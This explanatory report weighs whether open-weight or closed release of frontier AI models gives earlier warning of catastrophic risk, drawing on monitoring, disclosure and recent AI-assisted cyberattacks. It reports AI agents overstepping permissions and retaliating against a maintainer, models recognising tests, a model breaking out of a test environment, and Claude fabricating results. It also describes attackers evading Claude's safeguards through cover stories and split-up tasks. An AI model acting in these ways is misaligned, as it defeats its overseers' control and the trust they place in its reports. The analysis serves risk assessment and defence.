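# Open-weight or closed release of frontier AI models: which gives earlier warning of catastrophic risk?

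## Open-weight and closed release, and what a warning shot is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A company that trains one must decide who else may use it and on what terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on computers they control and sell access. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish leading models as files that anyone can download. This choice affects prices, competition and research. It also affects how dangers are discovered, because it determines who can observe a model in use and who can study its inner workings.

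### Weights, fine-tuning and the range of release options

The downloadable file holds the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training sets their values and is the main expense in building a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can use the finished model and pay only for the hardware to run it.

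They can also fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical notes or text in a language that the developer neglected. This costs little compared with the original training because the model already has the general skills. The same procedure can teach a model to draft contracts or to stop refusing requests for malware.

Between secrecy and full publication lie several intermediate arrangements.

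| Release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Limited access | Selected users, such as vetted security teams, try the model under the developer's control | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), before its general release |
| Public service | Anyone with an account sends requests through an app or an API (an interface for other software); some services also offer fine-tuning | Claude, ChatGPT |
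| Downloadable weights | Anyone can copy, run and alter the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4, GLM-5.3 since 28 August 2026 |
| Full open source | Anyone can also study the training data and code, and try to rebuild the model | OLMo, Pythia |

In the first three rows the weights stay with the developer, and the model is closed. People often call models in the fourth row "open source", which overstates what is released. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences also vary. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, contrasts DeepSeek's permissive terms with those of Kimi K3, which require hosting businesses above a revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement. Such conditions matter to companies with legal departments but do little to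 restrain anyone else. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for example, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

A developer can move a model down the table, towards open weights, but can't move it back up. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It published them two weeks later, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through an API, and finally it released the weights. Z.ai co-wrote that framework, so this is partly the company's own account.

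### What a developer can do after release

Requests to a closed model go to servers that the developer controls. The developer can log each request and the account that sent it. A filter, usually a separate and smaller model, can check the request and the draft answer for signs of misuse, such as weapons work, and block either. If an account keeps sending such requests, staff can ban it. If a new trick gets past the safeguards, they can search the logs for others who used it, then retrain the model or tighten the filter, and the fix reaches every user at once. As a last resort, they can withdraw the model.

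All of these powers depend on requests passing through the developer's systems. Users who download the weights run the model on hardware they own or rent, so their requests don't reach the developer.

- **Logging** ends because the developer receives no data.
- **Filters** become optional. They are separate programs, and a user who dislikes them leaves them switched off.
- **Bans** have no object, since running a file requires no account.
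- **Repairs** reach only the willing. The developer can publish a corrected version, but old copies go on working.
- **Withdrawal** stops new downloads from the official page. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, though a determined one can find a copy elsewhere.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a closed model then used in ChatGPT, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose downloaded copies OpenAI could not roll back. At the time of the paper, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

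The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when the weights are released, but it is weak. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it, and an attacker need not collect them, since the model will write them on request. One competent team can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such altered text models already exist. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because fine-tuning then has to teach the missing knowledge from scratch.

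The contrast is less clear in practice. Large open-weight models are expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. Many users therefore rent a model from a hosting company, which knows which models it serves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. Logs of open-weight use may well exist, then, but scattered among firms that did not build the model and may not know what to look for. Users who can afford private hardware avoid the hosts' logs altogether.

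Control over closed models is also imperfect. Users find wordings that get around refusals. Misuse is hard to identify in logs because an attacker's request to find flaws in a piece of software looks much like a request from the software's owner. Kapoor and colleagues call telling them apart a nontrivial classification problem. Thieves may also take the weights, and the public would then face an open-weight model that nobody had announced. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

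### What open weights are good for

The most practical benefit of open weights is privacy. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient or client data to a supplier. The model also stays the same, whereas hosted models can change without notice and developers regularly retire them. That is a nuisance for businesses and worse for scientists, who can no longer repeat an experiment on a retired model.

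Being able to adapt a model matters most to people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In September 2026 the best one was 60% of the price of the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a widely used capability index. But hosting is a drawback. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle.

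Published weights also let more firms compete, since a newcomer can build on a model it could not have afforded to train. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that open models do not reduce concentration further up the supply chain, in chips and computing.

Some research requires a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, but most commercial services provide only the answer. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims without asking permission, and can remove a model's safeguards to measure what it could do if misused. Tracing a bias or a dangerous skill to its origin also requires the training data, which few developers release.

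### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event that reveals a dangerous capability or behaviour while doing far less harm than a catastrophe. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in AI safety to a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that some writers apply it to any AI-caused event that arouses concern, while others reserve it for disasters with mass deaths. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires a global catastrophe and uses "warning sign" for anything that increases concern. The broader sense suits the question of early warning, because a global catastrophe would come too late to provide it.

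Suppose a few criminals with no special training use an AI model to break into a chain of hospitals and lock its records. The hospitals restore the records from backups within a week. Investigators then establish that the model found the security flaw and wrote the attack, work that required specialists a year earlier. The damage is limited, but the attack shows that untrained people could use a model against power grids too.

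Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reorganise a database and leave the access permissions alone. The agent grants itself wider permissions to finish the job faster, and an engineer notices and revokes them the same afternoon. The agent broke an instruction without anyone misusing it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests proposed alarm levels on ten past events, including a related real incident. After a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's proposed change, the agent researched the maintainer and targeted them in public, on its own initiative. The paper's criteria put the case at "alert" rather than "escalate".

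Either event serves as a warning only if someone notices it, traces it to the model and tells people who can act. The hospitals in the first example see locked files, which look the same whether a person or a model wrote the attack.

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, an essay on how people reacted to threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, makes the sharper objection that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, people can see the same event as a narrow escape or as a bug that the company has already patched. The chatbot's threats became a joke. This is a good argument against counting on warning shots to change policy. It has less force against the definition above, which depends on what an event reveals, not on whether anyone draws the right lesson. But it does mean that the quality of the evidence matters, since a full record of what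 the model did is harder to dismiss than a screenshot.

### Marginal risk and the capability gap

Almost any powerful model could help somebody do harm, so knowing that a model could do so barely helps in deciding whether to publish it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps: the analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents the evidence that open models increase the risk, assesses how easily new defences could respond, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. They checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

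They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged that open models added considerable risk of faked sexual images of real people, because the tools run on a laptop, are easy for novices to use and had already hurt people. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws. They made that judgment in February 2024, and Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 because of this skill suggests it is now out of date.

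The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. A new open-weight model may add a great deal to what a web search offers. If a closed model of equal skill already exists, the open-weight model adds no new capability to the world, and the extra risk comes from the missing logs, filters and bans. Bengio and colleagues stress that comparing each release only with the one before misses how small increments add up. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5%, none looks alarming, but the total grows by 63%. A warning shot would be most useful for risks that nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method covers only known ones.

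The capability gap is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Estimates published in 2026 range from about four months to just under a year. During the gap, a new capability is available only where a developer can log and block its use, but afterward people can use it without those controls.

### Three different dangers

Publishing a model's weights affects misuse by people more directly than it affects any other danger. A closed service can exclude some users, but published weights are available to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues note that people with money and expertise still have an advantage in using the very largest models. Defenders can also run the published model on their own networks to find flaws before attackers do.

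The effect of release is harder to judge for models that act outside human control. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, uses "loss of control" for cases in which a model departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. Tse and colleagues leave this danger out of their framework because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. This is weak reassurance when there are so few cases to learn from, and the group includes a publisher of open weights. Open release could plausibly increase or reduce the danger. Nobody can switch off every copy of a published model that misbehaves, but many more people can examine it for that tendency beforehand. A closed developer can switch its model off if it notices the misbehaviour, but while the model is only in internal use, the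 developer's own staff may be the only people in a position to notice.

The third danger is that a few companies or governments gain decisive power through AI. Publication helps more clearly here. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing this concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But openness spreads power only as long as capable developers keep publishing, and in 2026 those were mostly a handful of Chinese companies, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A provider's logs, though useful against criminals, are little help against this danger because the provider may be the one abusing the model.

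## The arguments about which kind of release gives earlier warning

Supporters of limited access think the developer is best placed to observe a danger and warn of it, because it has the logs and the strongest models. Supporters of open release would rather rely on people outside the company to do this.

### Logs

The older argument for limited access rests on the developer's logs.

1. A closed developer can record what people ask of its model and search the records for misuse.
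2. Nobody can do the same for all use of a published model.
3. Dangerous use often leaves a pattern across requests and accounts before it does serious harm.
4. So someone is more likely to notice dangerous use of a closed model in time.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out much of this case soon after Meta released Llama 2 for download. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 only as services. Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about misuse, but they also observed that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer can inspect the training examples. A customer who uploaded a thousand questions and answers about nerve agents would reveal the plan to the developer, but the developer would not see those examples if someone used them to fine-tune a downloaded copy. Seger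 and colleagues concluded that some coming models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

Tse and colleagues accept the second premise but suggest some partial substitutes for logs. Developers can put watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints in the model that identify altered copies. They can also study abuse of comparable closed models to guess how people are using the open ones, so oversight of open models would depend partly on closed ones. Tse and colleagues say these indirect signals do not make up for the missing logs. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes even their spread hard to track. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* extends the concern beyond misuse to models that escape their operators'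 control, because people can alter an open model with little oversight.

The first premise, that a closed provider's logs would reveal catastrophic misuse, is weaker than it looks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that under Anthropic's and OpenAI's data policies, a provider would probably have kept the conversations behind an engineered pandemic only if its filters had classified them as dangerous. Filters that failed to stop the misuse may well have failed to flag it too. An attacker could also split the work between several accounts and models, or avoid closely watched services altogether. Logs are therefore best at catching careless people, while careful ones can use good open-weight models instead.

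### A head start

Limited access may also buy time.

1. The most capable models are closed, so new dangerous capabilities appear in them first.
2. An open-weight model of equal ability follows some months later.
3. In the meantime, closed developers can discover the danger and tell others.
4. So governments and defenders have time to prepare, or to stop the open release.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, describes this view as the most common among the researchers its author met during a week at a research centre in August 2024. These researchers worked on keeping AI systems under human control, and most worried far more about models inside the leading companies than about open ones.

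*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, argues that reaching a new level of capability first is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanently keeping a given capability from criminals would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner proposes treating the time before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", during which power companies can repair their systems, DNA suppliers can start screening orders and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Delaying open releases would lengthen the buffer, and so would recognising sooner what the newest closed models will be able to do. On this view, spotting a capability three months earlier helps about as much as delaying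 its open release by three months.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, and she excludes AI takeover from her argument. She also warns that a new technique may suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded. The buffer would then be gone before anyone knew they needed it. A reader's comment under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives an example. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Seven months later, a set of only 1,000 worked examples made it possible to turn that model cheaply into one that reasons at length before it answers.

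Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further than Toner. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes his view that by the time an open equivalent of a closed model appears, closed systems could be so advanced that they would probably discover and stop any terrorist using the open one. The post objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone. The protection would also come only in the future, while models have already begun to give some help with biological weapons.

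### Many examiners

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, opposes restrictions on open-weight models. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI and Google, which keep their own best models closed, signed after it was published. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The US government was considering action against such models. Most of the letter concerns competition and customers' freedom to choose, but a passage on safety contains an argument about detection.

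1. Closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".
2. Anyone with the weights can test a model, including people whom the developer would never have invited.
3. A larger and more varied group of testers finds more problems, and finds them sooner.
4. So dangerous behaviour comes to light earlier in open-weight models.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, made a similar case a year earlier. It argued that auditors and regulators who have the weights can look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to plant backdoors in the code a model writes. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had applied the idea to loss of control in 2024, arguing that open models should be safer because so many people can scrutinise them.

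The signatories support the third premise with the history of open-source software. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that the benefit of having many people inspect the code mostly doesn't carry over to weights. Seger and colleagues had already explained why. A programmer who finds a fault in published software can point to the line, propose a correction and expect most users to install it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a fault can't be pinned to any single one. Finding a weakness takes long experiments, repairing it may be even harder, and users can ignore the repaired version.

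Much of this objection is about repair, but early warning only requires that somebody finds the weakness and tells others. Seger and colleagues give an example from 2023, when researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of open release, because attackers can use the method too. But the discovery also alerted the developers of three closed services to a shared flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that such flaws are harder to find with access to closed models alone.

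A more serious limit is that outsiders can examine only what developers publish, and the strongest models are closed. The developer of a closed model can notice a new and obvious capability months before outsiders do. Outsiders contribute most when the developer has overlooked something or has not disclosed it.

### Small harms first

Open release could also produce warnings that no researcher went looking for.

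1. Some people will misuse any capable model that they can download.
2. Models improve gradually, so the first successful misuse does limited damage.
3. Governments respond to visible harm far more readily than to forecasts.
4. So open release leads to small disasters, and a response to them, before large ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls the small disaster a "foreshock". Alexander applies the argument mainly to hacking. He expects criminals with open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, after which everyone will panic and ban the models, long before the internet collapses. He describes himself as neutral and doesn't recommend open release. He concludes that people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that give no foreshock. His main example is AI takeover, because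 a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning. He also admits that attempts at bioterrorism may be too rare to provide a warning before a catastrophe.

The same reasoning can count against closed models. A company's own staff are mostly cautious people, and filters limit what its customers can do. If few of them try the most harmful uses, a model's capacity for harm may grow over several versions before anyone finds out. With open weights, criminals try those uses at every stage, and the damage they manage is a rough measure of what the model can do. A policy of relying on harm to victims to measure risk is hard to defend. The warning would also come too late if open models were so far behind that closed models could already cause large harms by the time open ones caused small harms. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), Ryan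 Greenblatt also counts public awareness among the benefits of open weights, although he expects about 100,000 deaths a year from releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

Two of Alexander's premises are also in tension. His argument requires the harm to grow gradually, so that the first attacks are small, but it also requires those attacks to shock governments into acting. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event moves people when it is sudden and unexpected. Slowly worsening cyberattacks are neither, since people have heard for years that hackers will use AI, and they may get used to each new level of damage before the next one comes.

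Alexander cites COVID-19 as a case in which society ignored a threat and then reacted strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it had arrived. The LessWrong post cites the pandemic, with its 15 to 35 million excess deaths, as a case in which governments afterwards did surprisingly little to prevent the next one. Both readings can be true, because governments fought the disaster that was under way and then lost interest in future ones. A warning shot is useful only if people stay interested after the immediate harm has ended.

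### What closed developers may miss or withhold

The head start gives others no earlier warning if the developer doesn't disclose the danger. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* raises four objections of this kind.

Companies may not report what they find. When the post appeared, Anthropic had made what the author considered the strongest disclosure promises in the industry, but these covered only summaries of its tests on deployed models, not models still in development. Researchers also lack an agreed threshold for what counts as a serious loss of control. RAND found the same gap in the companies' published safety frameworks, which set no clear point at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Even if one company raises the alarm, others may go on publishing weights, and a single capable open model is enough to spread the danger. No government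 had committed to stopping them.

The strongest objection to the case for limited access is that companies may withhold evidence of risk. This is a particular problem of closed release, because the people who see the evidence first are often the ones it would embarrass, and reporting it could bring investigations and drive away customers. Disagreement about thresholds, stubborn competitors and slow legislators would make a warning from any source less effective, including one from an open-weight model.

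Publishing the evidence may not be enough to cause alarm either. Digital Spirits' newsletter article *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) notes that Anthropic described in April how its model Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment, but the description was in a 244-page document and drew little response. The article suggests that similar incidents in July, including an unreleased OpenAI model's intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, caused alarm partly because the companies themselves stressed that the incidents mattered.

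Laws could improve disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress proposed in summer 2026, would require reports of incidents and of the risks of models in internal use. He had not yet analysed the bill in detail and doubted how binding it would be. A law can require reports from a developer that holds the records, but when an open-weight model runs on a private machine, there may be no records and nobody who knows that a report is due.

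### Monitoring of use and examination of the model

Anthropic did not sign the letter (Willison, 2026), and three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's behalf. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes their weights. But he thinks open-weight models may carry more risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, because guarding them or monitoring their use is very hard and withdrawing them is impossible.

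Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he doubts its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects broad access to help attackers more, because an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

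The letter and the reply hardly contradict each other on early warning. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are difficult to trace. Amodei never denies that a closed model can fail without outsiders noticing. He is concerned with monitoring what people do with a model, while the signatories are concerned with examining the model itself. Tse and colleagues endorse both points, listing lost visibility first among the misuse risks of open release and outside scrutiny first among its benefits.

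| | Monitoring of use | Examination of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Requests, answers, accounts and the actions of AI agents | Test results, internal workings and behaviour after fine-tuning |
| Best at revealing | Misuse, and harmful actions during real work | Dangerous skills and tendencies that have not yet done harm |
| Who can do it for a closed model | The developer | The developer, and outsiders whom it admits |
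| Who can do it for an open-weight model | Hosts, for their own customers; only the user on a private machine | Anyone with the expertise and hardware |
| Likely to miss | Misuse that looks like ordinary work | Situations that testers don't think of |

The claim that openness makes AI easier to oversee can therefore be true of the right-hand column and false of the left. A closed developer can narrow its disadvantage by admitting more examiners. Seger and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as "structured access", in which researchers and auditors get the access they need for their work while the weights stay unpublished. Its weakness is that the developer chooses whom to admit. Hosting companies could similarly narrow the disadvantage of open-weight models by sharing their logs, but those logs would leave out use on private machines.

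Examination has also become less reliable because, as Tse and colleagues note, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass examination by thousands of outsiders, and its misbehaviour would show up only in records of ordinary work. This strengthens the case for using logs to detect loss of control as well as misuse.

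### When "warning shot" means whatever convinces people

All these arguments assume that people will recognise a warning when it comes. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, thinks this assumption is empty because the usual definition of a warning shot is "viciously circular". Sceptics say they will take a danger seriously after a warning shot, but when asked what would count as one, they in effect describe an event that makes them take the danger seriously. An incident that leaves them unmoved therefore doesn't count as a warning shot, and they can keep waiting for one.

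*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, contains this circularity. It defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. This makes it true by definition that convincing warning shots change policy-makers' minds, so no fact about open or closed release could count for or against that claim.

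Gwern also explains why people tend not to heed real warnings. An AI system's first attempts at deception will probably seem funny, as the Bing chatbot's threats did, and people may take the absence of harm as evidence of safety. People make the same mistake when they cite the near misses of the Cold War to show that nuclear war was never likely. When this happens repeatedly, investigators of industrial accidents call it the normalisation of deviance, in which each fault that causes no accident makes the next one seem more acceptable. Gwern goes too far in inferring that there will be no warning shots at all, because investigators regularly find earlier faults that revealed the danger but that people misinterpreted.

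Defining a warning shot by the danger it reveals avoids a circular definition. Whether anyone notices the danger, reports it and acts in time are then separate questions.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose that a catastrophe will happen unless somebody prevents it. A timely warning then requires four things, and its probability is the product of theirs:

**chance of timely warning = (event comes before catastrophe) × (noticed) × (disclosed) × (acted on in time)**

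The event is a smaller incident or a finding that reveals the danger. It is "noticed" when someone recognises it as a sign of what the model can or tends to do, and "disclosed" when that knowledge reaches outsiders who could respond. Each factor is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, so the factors can be multiplied even though the steps influence one another.

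The numbers below are invented. They show how the arguments interact and are not estimates of anything.

| Invented case | Event comes first | Noticed | Disclosed | Acted on in time | Timely warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.144 |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2025 |
| Closed, with better disclosure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.288 |

In this example, the closed developer notices more because it has logs, but it often keeps what it sees quiet. Under open release, victims and independent researchers notice less but have little reason to hide what they find. Open release leads, 0.2025 to 0.144. If a law or a change of habit raised the closed developer's disclosure from 0.4 to 0.8, closed release would lead with 0.288. The two are level when disclosure is about 0.56. If the other numbers are right, which kind of release gives earlier warning depends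 on how often companies report what they see.

Alexander's foreshocks raise the table's first factor for open release, at least for hacking. The letter's many examiners raise the second for open models, and provider logs raise it for closed ones. Toner's buffer affects the last factor because it gives people longer to act before a capability spreads. Nobody can withdraw a published model after the warning, which counts against open release on this factor, but the table gives both sides 0.5. If the open figure were 0.35 instead, the chance of a timely warning would fall to 0.142 and open release would lose its advantage.

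A better chance of warning doesn't by itself mean less risk, because the choice of release may also change how often a catastrophe is on its way in the first place. Call this the underlying hazard and set it at 1 for closed release. Suppose that open release raises it by half, to 1.5, because more people can misuse the model. Suppose too that a timely warning always averts the disaster. The risk that remains is the hazard multiplied by the chance that no timely warning comes:

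- **Closed:** 1 × (1 − 0.144) = 0.856
- **Open:** 1.5 × (1 − 0.2025) = 1.5 × 0.7975 = 1.196

With the figures in the table, open release gives better warning than closed release but still leaves about 40% more risk. Its chance of a timely warning would have to be about 0.43, more than double the table's figure, to make up for its greater hazard. If defenders gained more from open models than attackers did, as the letter's signatories expect, open release would have both the lower hazard and the better warning.

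Given the table's figures for warning, open release becomes the riskier choice if it raises the hazard by more than about 7%. If a timely warning averts only half of the disasters, that threshold falls to about 3%.

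## Misuse seen by a provider and misuse seen only by its victims

Hackers have now used AI often enough to test two of these arguments against real events. One is that providers can detect misuse early from their logs, and the other is that misuse of open models does small, visible harm that prompts people to act. In September 2025 Anthropic found an espionage campaign in its own records. A year later, organisations in several countries reported a much larger wave of attacks, and the attackers seem to have used cheap open-weight models in many of them.

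### The espionage campaign of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

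The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked like routine technical work. A filter that checks one request at a time is unlikely to detect such an operation. Anthropic says that it eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity, which only someone with records of many requests could have seen.

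Anthropic could also see from the logs how the group worked. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests at several per second, far faster than anyone can type. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work by itself, while people picked the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to take.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them and told the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. It later improved its filters for cyberattacks and began building a system to detect autonomous attacks sooner. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody could have done most of this. Some victims might have noticed a break-in, but each would have seen only its own part of the campaign.

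It is harder to tell whether Anthropic caught the campaign early. The company did not publish the date of the first attack or the number of accounts it banned, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. It concedes that the attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. It also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning an account doesn't remove intruders from a victim's network.

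Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account, above all the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, for other defenders to look for in their own records. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. Some of its own evidence points to a less capable attacker. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check everything it reported. These are good reasons to distrust the percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that Anthropic found the campaign through its logs.

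Anthropic published its findings on 13 November 2025, about two months after it detected the group. It predicted that the techniques would spread and said that groups with less experience and money could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) quotes US senator Chris Murphy, who warned in response that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow".

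### Other misuse of closed models

Providers have since reported many more cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malware, lists 37 numbered groups under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Google describes an experimental malicious program that used Google's Gemini model while running. The program's code contained the model's name and an access key, so Google knew which model it used. Google disabled the assets behind the program while the program still seemed unable to break into a network.

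Outsiders have also discovered misuse of closed models. The US security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. The groups' victims included health-care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. All four groups had left their servers open to anyone on the web, so the researchers could see that they mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

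Nobody had publicly reported these four groups before. Anthropic may have known about some of them, because a provider can ban an account without announcing it. But the public learned of them because the attackers were careless, even though the developer of the model they used most keeps logs.

Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* covers another case that an outside company, Gambit, described. Claude at first refused the hacker's requests and identified them as malicious, but the hacker eventually got past its safeguards. When Claude didn't help, the hacker switched to ChatGPT, so neither provider's logs would have shown the whole operation. Claude's early refusals were still a useful signal, provided someone at Anthropic could follow them up.

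Such signals may become harder to read. In a separate analysis of malicious users, Anthropic found that the most dangerous ones asked about different techniques from the others. It expects this difference to fade as AI-assisted hacking becomes common. The better clue will then be the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack. The 2025 campaign, for example, received a risk score of 100 but did not stand out in the number of techniques it used. A provider receives the requests that such software sends, but usually has to infer the rest.

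### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the later attacks involved ARTEX, a free program that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in summer 2026. It connects a language model to tools for testing a network's security and lets the model run the tests with little supervision. Users can connect it to Claude or GPT as well as to open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

Attackers were using the program by August, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In South Korea, they stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers went through a supplier of backup services and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The FBI says the program lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once, much as Anthropic had predicted a year earlier.

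The Record's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) adds that attacks on financial institutions caused national scandals in South Korea and Japan. Microsoft attributes the attack on the backup supplier to Chinese state-backed hackers.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, based on what victims had told it. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the NCSC as explaining that attackers were combining programs of this kind with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The effects ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems.

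The NCSC seems to have needed roughly eight to twelve weeks to recognise and announce a rise in attacks that began in September. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software companies were repairing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, when the agency's chief executive warned of a coming surge, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. These statements don't strictly contradict the agency's later announcement, since attacks can increase a good deal and still lag behind the number of newly discovered flaws.

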